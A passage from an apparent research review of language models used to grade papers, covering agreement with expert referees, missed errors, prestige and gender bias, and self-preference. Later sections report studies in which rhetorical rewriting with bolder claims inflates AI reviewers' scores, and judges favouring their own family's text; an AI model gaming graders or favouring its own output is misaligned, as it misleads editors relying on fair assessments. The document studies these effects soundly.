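That comparison flatters the model, because an average of several experts is less noisy than one expert. If each paper has *k* experts, and two experts correlate at *r*, the model's expected correlation with a single expert is

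*ρ*₁ = *ρ* × √[(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*],

where *ρ* is its correlation with the average. With *k* = 1.9, *r* = 0.43 and *ρ* = 0.52, this gives 0.44, almost the same as the agreement between two experts. Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Pro is about as useful as one more expert rater. The five other models showed a similar pattern, and those built to reason did better than the lightweight ones.

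The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes account of how far apart the ratings are as well as their order, is less favourable. It was 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. The model differed from the experts most on papers they rated very high or very low, and those papers weigh heavily in this correlation. With 45 papers, a few such cases could account for much of the difference, but an editor looking for the very best and very worst papers has reason to worry about them.

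The results by criterion are below. The last column shows how much higher GPT-5 Pro's ratings were on average.

| Criterion | Rank correlation between two experts | GPT-5 Pro with experts' average | GPT-5 Pro minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
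| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

GPT-5 Pro did comparatively well on advancing knowledge and global relevance, the criteria closest to importance. This result is more encouraging than that of the finance study by Lu and colleagues, in which general models' scores for significance did not reliably predict publication. But the papers included well-known work, some of it years old, and GPT-5 Pro's training data may have included discussions of it. The researchers told the model to ignore any prior knowledge of the authors and the paper's history, but they accept that they can't rule out its influence.

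Unpublished conference submissions largely avoid that problem, and there too the models compare well with a single person. Guo took the average rating of two human reviewers and measured how well a third reviewer and a model each matched it. On 99 papers, the rank correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for the third reviewer. On 119 papers, it was 0.31 and 0.32 for two GPT models and 0.14 for the third reviewer. The 95% ranges for all three differences just include zero, so the safer conclusion is that the models did at least about as well as one reviewer, which is not a high standard.

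### What the graders find wrong

Graders also differ in which faults they mention. In Guo's reviews, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards questioned a paper's novelty in 46% to 83% of reviews, while the GPT and Gemini models did so in at most 21%. In at least half of their reviews, GPT models reported that the claims went beyond the evidence. Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, while the older Opus versions, 4.6 to 4.8, never did.

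Even when the models find the same fault, they weigh it differently. Four models found that the abstract of one award-winning paper didn't match a later section, and they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

Planting known errors in papers shows more clearly what a grader misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed, so the systems miss partly different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

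Litvak did not count false alarms, and a grader that flags everything will catch a lot of errors. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), models read thousands of articles from the publisher MDPI and answered whether each contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B, one of the graders in the 2025 experiment, answered yes for 97% to 100% of the articles in each journal. GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for 58% in the journal *Humanities* and for 90% or more in several others. The choice of model mattered much more than the journal. When the researchers checked 30 articles, they found plausible errors in only two, and both were too complex to be sure about.

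Models agree much more often on narrow questions with a checkable answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another study with planted errors, three models from different companies judged whether a review had caught a given error, and they were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. Some of that agreement was easy to reach if most reviews plainly caught or missed the error, but the result suggests that models disagree over grades more because they weigh faults differently than because they read the text differently.

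Several models reviewing the same paper can still miss the same weaknesses. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised appeared in none of the eight models' reviews. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

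Wei and colleagues also had nine models decide on each submission from its reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. The human reviews have an advantage in this test whatever their quality, because the conferences based their decisions on them.

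## How graders respond when names and institutions are visible

Most economics referees see who wrote the papers they review, and a grader that received submissions the same way would too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested what difference this makes in their 330-paper experiment. They showed each grader every paper blind, under 20 author names and under six universities. Ten of the names belonged to leading economists in RePEc's rankings, and the other ten were randomly invented and had no affiliation. Each group had five men and five women.

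The table shows how many points each label added to the grade, on the scale of 1 to 6, compared with the blind version. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous men | +0.393* | +0.026 | +0.401* | +0.230* |
| Famous women | +0.289* | −0.039 | +0.347* | +0.181* |
| Invented men | +0.085* | −0.053 | +0.014 | +0.029 |
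| Invented women | +0.103* | −0.081* | +0.029 | +0.040 |
| MIT | +0.221* | +0.115* | +0.118* | +0.109* |
| Harvard | +0.242* | +0.082 | +0.118* | +0.179* |
| London School of Economics | +0.145* | −0.012 | +0.055 | +0.070* |
| University of Cape Town | +0.052 | −0.061 | −0.045 | +0.030 |
| Nanyang Technological University | +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.045 | +0.070* |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.030 | −0.148* | −0.082* | −0.015 |

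A famous man's name added about 0.4 points to grades from GPT-4o mini and Gemma. It added less to LLaMA's grades, which were already close to the maximum, and almost nothing to Claude's. For GPT-4o mini, the increase was about 85% as large as the gap in grades between papers from the top 25 journals and papers from the bottom 25. The figure was 86% for LLaMA, 69% for Gemma and 4% for Claude. Claude and Gemma track hidden journal rank about equally closely but respond very differently to fame, so how closely a grader tracks rank does not predict how much a famous name sways it.

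Famous women gained less than famous men, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe as a penalty for women. But GPT-4o mini, Gemma and LLaMA all graded the invented women slightly higher than the invented men. The experiment did not choose men and women who were equally famous, so the famous women may have gained less because they were less well known.

The paper also says that invented names made no significant difference, but its table shows significant differences for GPT-4o mini and, with women's names, for Claude. This matters because each graded paper had only one blind grade, and those 330 grades are the baseline for every effect in a column of the table. If they happened to be low, every label would appear to help. Comparing famous names with invented ones avoids this problem. The advantage of a famous man's name over an invented man's was 0.39 points with Gemma, 0.31 with GPT-4o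 mini, 0.20 with LLaMA and 0.08 with Claude.

### Claude's reaction to universities

Claude barely responded to famous names but did respond to universities. It added 0.115 points for MIT and took off 0.148 for Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. That gap of 0.26 points was the widest of any grader, compared with 0.20 for Gemma, 0.19 for GPT-4o mini and 0.12 for LLaMA. An editor who chose Claude because famous names barely affected its scores would still have a grader that scored papers differently depending on where their authors worked.

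The experiment can't separate the effect of a university's prestige from that of its country, because the three most famous universities are in the United States and Britain and the other three are in South Africa, Singapore and Thailand. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache separated the two in one of their experiments on candidates for jobs, grants and loans by adding a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige raised scores by 0.19 points out of 10 and being in a developed country raised them by 0.13, so both could have contributed to the low grades for Chulalongkorn.

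### Ten papers from three branches of science

GPT-4o mini also favours prestigious universities outside economics, but less strongly. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had the model assess ten articles in the physical, biological and social sciences from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. They combined 40 invented names with four universities and ran each combination 50 times per paper on each of five tasks, such as scoring the paper or deciding whether to reject it. They paired Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious public universities in the same states, so differences between countries could not affect the comparison.

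When a paper listed a less prestigious university, the model lowered its quality score by 1.0% as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer. The editor's penalty was largest in the social sciences (1.7%) and smallest in the physical sciences (0.5%). The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference barely significant at the 5% level. In the economics experiment, the gap between MIT and Chulalongkorn was about 5% of GPT-4o mini's average grade, although the two universities are also in different countries and the experiment used a different scale.

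Gender made little difference by itself, but women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in reviewer scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections. This result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The audit used only ten papers, all good enough for *PNAS*, so it provides little evidence about submissions near the line between acceptance and rejection, where Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more.

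### Ratings and the probabilities behind them

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of models. They gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and showed each paper under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. They then compared every rating given under a highly ranked university with every rating given under a lower-ranked one.

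The study measures each rating in two ways. The "hard" rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 to which the model gives the highest probability. The "soft" rating is the average of all ten numbers, weighted by the model's probability for each. For Gemini and GPT-4o mini, the study reports only hard ratings.

The table shows results for seven of the models on accepted papers. The last two columns show how often the higher-ranked university won, excluding ties.

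| Grader | Hard rating: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins / tie | Share of wins, hard | Share of wins, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% / 67.4% | 77% | – |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 74% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% / 80.5% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% / 78.5% | 71% | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 61% | 67% |
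| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% / 9.5% / 76.9% | 59% | 54% |

With soft ratings, the higher-ranked university won 68.6% of all Ministral's comparisons, up from 4.3% with hard ratings. The researchers conclude that alignment, the later training meant to make models helpful and harmless, hides a bias without removing it. There may be a simpler explanation, because soft ratings mostly turn ties into wins. For example, a soft rating of 6.21 beats one of 6.19, but the hard ratings are both 6. Without ties, the preference for higher-ranked universities is about as strong by either measure. Soft ratings can still reveal a small bias that whole numbers conceal, but a higher percentage of wins does not mean a larger effect on the score.

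Every model also gave the higher rating more often to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and most favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. In some reviews, the models gave affiliation as a reason for their rating. One called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon University, and another took a University of Lagos affiliation as a warning of limited resources.

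### Famous authors and invented CVs

Results for one model may not apply to another from the same company. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave famous economists no measurable bonus, but the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured famous researchers in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026). Sajeva and Merialdo had four models score abstracts from five fields, first without a famous name and then with one. In two other experiments, they added an invented CV that made the first author look either accomplished or undistinguished.

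Weak CVs changed scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names. Claude and Mixtral 8x7B lowered their scores most for weak CVs, but strong CVs did not significantly change either model's scores. Llama 3 70B raised its scores most for strong CVs and also clearly favoured famous authors. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more biased because they have learned more about authors and institutions.

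Their method may exaggerate these effects. Many abstracts already had top scores, so in the detailed comparisons the researchers looked for increases among the lowest-scoring 10% and decreases among the highest-scoring abstracts. Unusually low first scores will tend to rise after almost any change to the prompt, and unusually high ones will tend to fall. A control with irrelevant text in place of the CV would show how much of the change has nothing to do with the author.

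### Two audits that found no bias

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to place 200 papers in journal quartiles, from Q1 (the top 25% of journals) to Q4. Each model saw every paper with no affiliation, with the US National Institutes of Health as the affiliation, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute as the affiliation. They found no significant effect of affiliation, although Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) and Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) came close to significance.

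The models' decisions barely followed the real quartiles, each of which contained 50 papers. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs and the number of papers each model placed in each quartile when it saw no affiliation.

| Grader | Exact accuracy | Placed in Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 54 | 101 | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 6 | 51 | 143 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 0 | 24 | 157 | 19 |
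| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 29% | 3 | 73 | 113 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 37 | 148 | 15 | 0 |

Answering "Q2" every time would be exactly right for 25% of papers and within one quartile for 75%, while the models were within one quartile for 76% to 84%. When a grader puts most papers in the same quartile, there is little room for a bias to show in its grades.

The choice of affiliations also made the comparison weak, because Walter Reed is a well-known medical research institute. The researchers used a statistical test meant for separate groups of papers, although each model had graded the same papers three times, so a paired test would have been more sensitive. All five models placed slightly more papers in the top two quartiles with the NIH label than with the Walter Reed label, 21 more out of 1,000 in total. The study is therefore evidence against a large bias but doesn't rule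 out a small one.

The second audit has a similar weakness. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Pixtral Large on 165 ICLR papers labelled with prestigious universities, invented minor ones and no university. The average scores under the prestigious and minor universities were 7.44 and 7.38 for Qwen, and 7.13 and 7.08 for Pixtral. These differences are small mainly relative to the full ten-point scale, and the models used little of it. When they read only the text of blind papers, their average scores for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, lay between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

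### Newer models and ordinary names

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all much newer models. Each model gave the writing in four of Popov's own texts a score out of 10, with a filename such as "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Chen" included in the prompt. In the study's published contrasts, "Sergey" raised scores by about 0.12 points for GPT, 0.25 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini compared with a plain filename. The experiment shows that a label with little information can still affect a score, but it doesn't test prestige, because the names were ordinary and none of the texts was a research paper.

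The effect of a label also depended on the text. Gemini scored "Chen" only 0.05 points below "Sergey" on average, but 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. An average effect close to zero, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to famous economists, could therefore result from higher scores for some papers and lower scores for others.

Popov's results fit a pattern in the older audits, where showing any author could affect the assessment. GPT-4o mini gave economics papers slightly higher grades with an invented name than with none. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, adding an author reduced reviewer rejections by 1.7 percentage points, and naming a less prestigious university offset only part of that reduction. The estimate is based on only 500 blind responses, whose rejection rate could vary by about a percentage point by chance.

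Adding an author and university to a paper can shift different models' decisions in different directions. In the 2025 version of *Justice in Judgment*, QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers to acceptance when the prompt included a higher-ranked university, and 17.5% when it included a lower-ranked one. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B moved accepted papers to rejection, 17.5% of them with the higher-ranked university and 23.8% with the lower-ranked one. For both models, adding an author changed more decisions than the choice of university did, although some decisions might have changed after any edit to the prompt. An editor should therefore not compare scores for papers graded blind with scores for papers graded with the author shown.

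### Changing the journal's name

No published experiment seems to have changed only the journal's name on a research paper and measured how a model's grade responded. In the closest study, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compared candidates who had published in *Nature* with candidates who had published in a peripheral journal. They say that no earlier study had tested journal prestige separately from institutional prestige. In their data, the journal's effect was 5.7 times the university's. It was also larger for candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (2.13 points) than for those from MIT (1.75), perhaps partly because the MIT candidates' scores had less room to rise.

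These figures don't measure how a journal's name would affect the grade of a paper, which a grader can judge directly. Submissions don't normally name a journal that has accepted them, so the question matters less for screening submissions than for grading published research, as in a national assessment or a hiring decision.

### How human reviewers react to a famous author

In the best-known comparable experiment on people, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe it, Huber and colleagues (2022) sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance manuscript co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. The share recommending rejection was 65.4% when reviewers saw only the lesser-known author's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 22.6% when they saw the laureate's.

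An unknown author's name hurt the paper with human reviewers, whereas invented names slightly helped papers graded by GPT-4o mini. But the human experiment used one manuscript and one pair of authors, so it can't show how much a famous name typically helps. Pataranutaporn and colleagues add that the manuscript had not yet been peer reviewed, so reviewers had more to object to than the graders in their own study, which read published papers. They also question whether the effect would be as large in real editorial decisions, where more is at stake.

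Other evidence also suggests that prestige affects models less than people. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5's acceptance rate for abstracts varied by 1.7 percentage points with the prestige of the affiliation, compared with 12.5 points in earlier work on people. These figures, too, come from different papers and settings. To find out whether a model is less biased than the referees it might replace, researchers would need to give both the same manuscripts under the same labels, which Howell and colleagues see as the natural next step.

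### Hiding the authors

Howell et al. and Pataranutaporn et al. both recommend removing names and affiliations before a model grades a paper. Telling the model to be fair is less reliable, because earlier studies cited by Howell et al. found that such instructions often reduce bias only superficially. Removing the names probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since GPT-4o's scores in the finance study by Lu et al. helped predict publication even after adjusting for the authors' reputation.

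Anonymous review changes outcomes even though human reviewers can often guess the author. Howell and colleagues describe a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which it reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. A model should be easier to blind, because the editor controls everything it sees, but it may recognise the paper. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from their ten articles, GPT-4o mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them. It had no internet access, and the published versions were newer than its training data, but that data had included earlier drafts or news coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the articles.

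This is a serious problem for economics, where drafts often circulate for years. Models are most likely to recognise papers that have already attracted attention, so blinding may remove a penalty for unknown authors while well-known authors keep their advantage. Newer training data will include more drafts, and a grader with web search can look up the title. Before relying on blind grades, an editor could ask the model who wrote each paper in a sample of submissions, though a paper's reputation might influence the model even when it can't name who wrote it.

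The rest of the text may also identify the authors. Alharbi removed acknowledgements and reference lists because thanking colleagues and citing one's own work can reveal who wrote a paper. But without the references, a grader has less basis for judging what is new in the paper or whether its sources support it. An editor could instead keep the reference list and rewrite phrases such as "in our earlier work". Popov also recommends scrambling the file's metadata, since a filename alone changed scores.

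Some score differences will remain even when the model can't identify anyone. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which scores varied with the first author's country, although the model wasn't given it. In another study, also without author details, papers with male first authors scored slightly higher relative to expert ratings. The models may have picked up clues in the writing, or authors from different groups may work on different topics, and hiding names would remove neither cause. To test whether the writing is responsible, researchers would have to change the prose while keeping the research the same.

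## How a grade depends on both the model that wrote the paper and the model that grades it

When a language model writes or rewrites a paper, the grade depends on both the model that produced the text (the generator) and the model that scores it (the grader). A generator may write papers that every grader scores highly or papers that only one grader scores highly, and an editor who uses a single grader can't tell the difference.

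### Separating the generator from the grader

A simple model splits each grade into five parts:

grade = overall mean + grader's severity + generator's average quality + grader–generator interaction + noise.

The severity term is negative for a harsh grader and positive for a generous one. The quality term is how far a generator's papers score above or below the overall mean, averaged across all graders. The interaction is what remains for a particular pairing of generator and grader after accounting for these terms and averaging out the noise over many papers.

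In an invented example, graders E and F both score papers by generators X and Y.

| | Generator X | Generator Y | Grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader E | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Grader F | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Generator's average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The average grade E gives is 0.5 below the overall mean of 4.7, and the average grade X's papers receive is 0.1 above it. Without an interaction, E would give X's papers 4.7 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 4.3. It gives them 4.5, so the interaction is +0.2. The same calculation gives −0.2 for E with Y, −0.2 for F with X and +0.2 for F with Y. X's papers score higher than Y's on average and when E grades them, but lower when F does. A grader's severity can't cause this reversal, because it shifts the grades of every generator's papers by the same amount.

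An interaction between grader and generator can arise without favouritism. A grader that gives nearly every paper the same score will seem to favour whichever generator writes the worst papers, because it deducts too little for their faults.

Studies of other kinds of text suggest that the severity term is usually large. In Sunkavalli's essay study, it accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores. On one set of school essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. Averaging a model's scores over many questions doesn't remove severity. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), which studies tests that average scores this way, differences in severity between graders made up more than 94% of the variance of the final result under the default settings.

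Noise is easier to reduce. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini scored the same short answers 50 times, and differences between the answers accounted for about 58% of the variance in single scores. By a standard formula, averaging three runs would raise that to about 80%.

### The 120 AI-written papers

The 1,220-paper experiment included 20 papers from each of six generators, so it can in principle separate these terms. In most places, Pataranutaporn and colleagues list the generators as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.1 405B, but their methods section instead lists GPT-4o mini and "Claude 3.5 Haiku with extended reasoning capabilities". Claude 3.5 Haiku had no extended reasoning mode, so the Claude papers more likely came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

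Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the paper. Claude's papers scored highest with nearly every grader, so their advantage comes mainly from the model that wrote them rather than from any one pairing of writer and grader. After adjustment for length and field, they scored about a point above papers from the top 25 journals in some cases. LLaMA's papers scored much lower, with adjusted scores often close to or below those of the journal papers.

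With all six generators combined, GPT-4o mini rated the AI papers about 0.5 points above papers from the top 25 journals, while the other three graders placed them level with papers from journals ranked 76–100 or slightly lower. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini rates AI papers more favourably than human papers from unranked journals. The adjusted result is stronger than that, because its baseline is the top 25 journals. GPT-4o mini gave these high grades even though it was the most consistent of the four at identifying the papers as AI-written.

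The results for individual generators are hard to reconcile with the combined results. If a grader placed Claude's papers at +1 and all the AI papers at an average of −0.5, the papers from the other five generators would have to average −0.8. Yet the paper describes even LLaMA's weak results as often close to zero. The order of the generators is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

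The January 2025 version of the study contained an early sign of GPT-4o mini's generosity. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that it rated three papers by o1 about as likely to pass an editor's first screening as papers from the top five journals. But it recommended acceptance or very minor revision for under 10% of the AI submissions, compared with about 30% of the top-five ones. When the prompt described a leading journal's standards in more detail, both figures were about 12%. Because this version used only one generator and one grader, it couldn't show whether o1 had written good papers or GPT-4o mini was unusually generous to them.

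### The length adjustment behind the +0.5

The AI papers averaged 1,427 words, compared with 12,335 for the whole sample and about 16,400 for the top 25 journals. The regression adjusts for length, so the +0.5 compares an AI paper with a top-journal paper of the same length, but hardly any top-journal papers are that short.

The size of the adjustment can be estimated from GPT-4o mini's length coefficients in the experiment with author names:

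length effect = 0.009 × (words/100) − 0.002 × (words/100)²/100.

This gives 0.12 points for a paper of 1,427 words and 0.81 for one of 12,335 words, a difference of about 0.7. Compared with the average top-25 paper, the difference is about 0.8. Both differences are larger than the +0.5, so before the adjustment GPT-4o mini probably graded the AI papers about 0.3 points below papers from the top 25 journals.

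This check is rough. The coefficients come from a different experiment, which used 330 human-written papers and no AI-written ones, and rounding alone means the adjustment for a top-25 paper could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 points. The original adjustment is also rough. No journal in the sample averages under 5,000 words, so the regression extrapolates from mostly long papers to much shorter ones. For an editor, the unadjusted grade is probably more useful, since a 1,400-word economics paper is usually missing things a full paper needs.

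GPT-4o mini still differs from the other graders without the adjustment. The same calculation gives adjustments of about 1.6 points for Claude, 1.3 for Gemma and 0.8 for LLaMA, so those graders probably placed the AI papers one to two points below papers from the top 25 journals before adjustment. GPT-4o mini gave papers from unranked journals much lower scores, so it wasn't just scoring everything similarly. It seems to have given AI-written papers as a group unusually high scores, but there is little reason to think it rated them above the best human work.

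### Two rewriters and five graders

AI-written papers differ from human ones in their research as well as their prose, so a cleaner test is to have several models rewrite the same human papers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* with 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote every paper in several ways, with instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning. This produced 4,080 new versions, for a total of 4,200 papers including the originals. Five models then graded them under a standard prompt and under a strict one that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings.

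In one part of the study, the rewriters made six changes at once. They presented each paper's evidence, novelty and scope more boldly, made its contributions easier to find, and used more formal and more sophisticated language. The graders rated papers from 1 to 10, and the table shows the average change in rating from the original to the rewritten version. Because each grader rated both versions, its severity doesn't affect the change.

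| Grader | GPT-5.5's rewrite, standard | Opus 4.8's rewrite, standard | GPT-5.5's rewrite, strict | Opus 4.8's rewrite, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.04 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.47 | +0.28 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | +0.19 | −0.11 | +0.19 |

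All five graders, including GPT-5.5, gave a larger boost to papers rewritten by Opus 4.8 than to those rewritten by GPT-5.5. The size of this advantage varied by grader. It was smaller than average when GPT-5.5 was grading (0.10 points compared with 0.27 under the standard prompt), which could mean that GPT-5.5 slightly favours its own text. But its scores also moved less than most when papers changed in other ways, and that alone may explain the smaller gap.

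In another part of the study, self-preference was more likely to appear because each rewriter reviewed its own first rewrite and then used that review to revise the paper again. Even so, the share of papers that GPT-5.5 rated 6 or higher was about 7 percentage points lower for its own revised versions than for the originals under each prompt. For Opus 4.8's revised versions, the share that GPT-5.5 rated 6 or higher was 21 points above the originals under the standard prompt and 15 points above under the strict one.

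When Li and colleagues tested the six changes separately, the presentation of evidence and novelty affected ratings most. Across all conditions, emphasising a paper's existing evidence raised its rating by 0.29 points, and playing that evidence down lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised the rating by 0.19 and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35, so an author could lose more by being cautious than they would gain by being bold. The strict prompt lowered the average rating of these rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93 but did not consistently reduce the effect of rewriting.

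Opus 4.8's advantage may not come only from style. Automatic checks covered items such as references, equations and code, but no one required each sentence to keep its exact meaning, so Opus may have made some claims stronger than they were in the original. The graders also usually reviewed each version only once. Papers with low first scores tended to rise and those with high first scores to fall, as would happen if some first scores had been too low or too high by chance.

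Baumann and colleagues had two GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers, and scores tended to rise more when a GPT model graded the rewrites than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This looks more like self-preference, but because both rewriters were GPT models, the GPT graders may respond more strongly to any AI rewrite. Li and colleagues' results make this plausible, since GPT-5 mini gave a larger boost to Opus's rewrites than Claude Sonnet 5 did.

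### Measuring self-preference

High scores for AI-written work are weak evidence that a model favours its own text. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones, but the AI papers may have been better, or the reviewers may have liked any model's prose. To account for quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a grader's score for its own text with an outside "gold" judgement, which stands in for the text's real quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it. Using ranks also removes differences in how severely models grade, which matters because a generous grader would appear to favour itself if raw scores were compared.

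In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that how biased a judge appears depends on which scores are compared. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. No model judged its own text, but judges did see text from other models in their family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points and other families' answers an average of 46%, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. This difference between the judges can't be read as bias alone, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

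A better comparison keeps the writer fixed and changes the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of the points, 7.6 percentage points less than Qwen's own judge did. They gave Yi's answers 42.1%, again 7.6 percentage points less than Yi's own judge did. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain part of this, because judges tended to find their own family's text more predictable, and adjusting for that reduced the measured effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, because swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

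A judge can also choose its own bad answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating four earlier studies with a control. When a judge had answered a question badly, the control replaced its answer with another model's bad answer. On average, the judge chose the replacement almost as often as it had chosen its own answer. Only about 10% of the self-preference reported in the earlier studies remained after this correction.

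The remainder varied widely. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. On news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior text. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, on texts far shorter than research papers. But their point about uncertainty may matter even more for papers, because graders can rarely check research against known answers.

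### AI reviews of AI-assisted papers

The largest study of real peer review finds little sign of favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had substantial help from AI. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, however, AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than other reviews, and the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for other papers.

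Most of that difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review, the extra increase for AI-assisted papers was only 0.10 points (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers, the effect was not significant in the original regression. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones.

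They found the same pattern in reviews written entirely by GPT-4o, which gave almost every paper a 6 or 7. On a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions, GPT-4o appeared to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.63 points more than human reviewers did. On accepted papers from the three conferences, the difference was close to zero. A grader with no favouritism could produce the 0.63-point difference. Human reviewers without AI help gave AI-assisted papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 an average of 4.15 and other papers 5.12, so a grader that gave every paper the same score would seem to favour the AI-assisted ones by 0.97 points.

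Conferences for AI-written research clearly show that some models grade more harshly than others, but not whether a model's harshness depends on which model wrote the paper. At Agents4Science in October 2025, AI systems wrote most of the content and acted as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave the 253 complete submissions an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. GPT-5 was the harshest grader even though GPT models had helped to write 62.5% of the accepted papers. It may still have favored GPT's papers by grading the others even more harshly, but the paper doesn't break the scores down by which model wrote each submission.

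### What the 2025 experiment is missing

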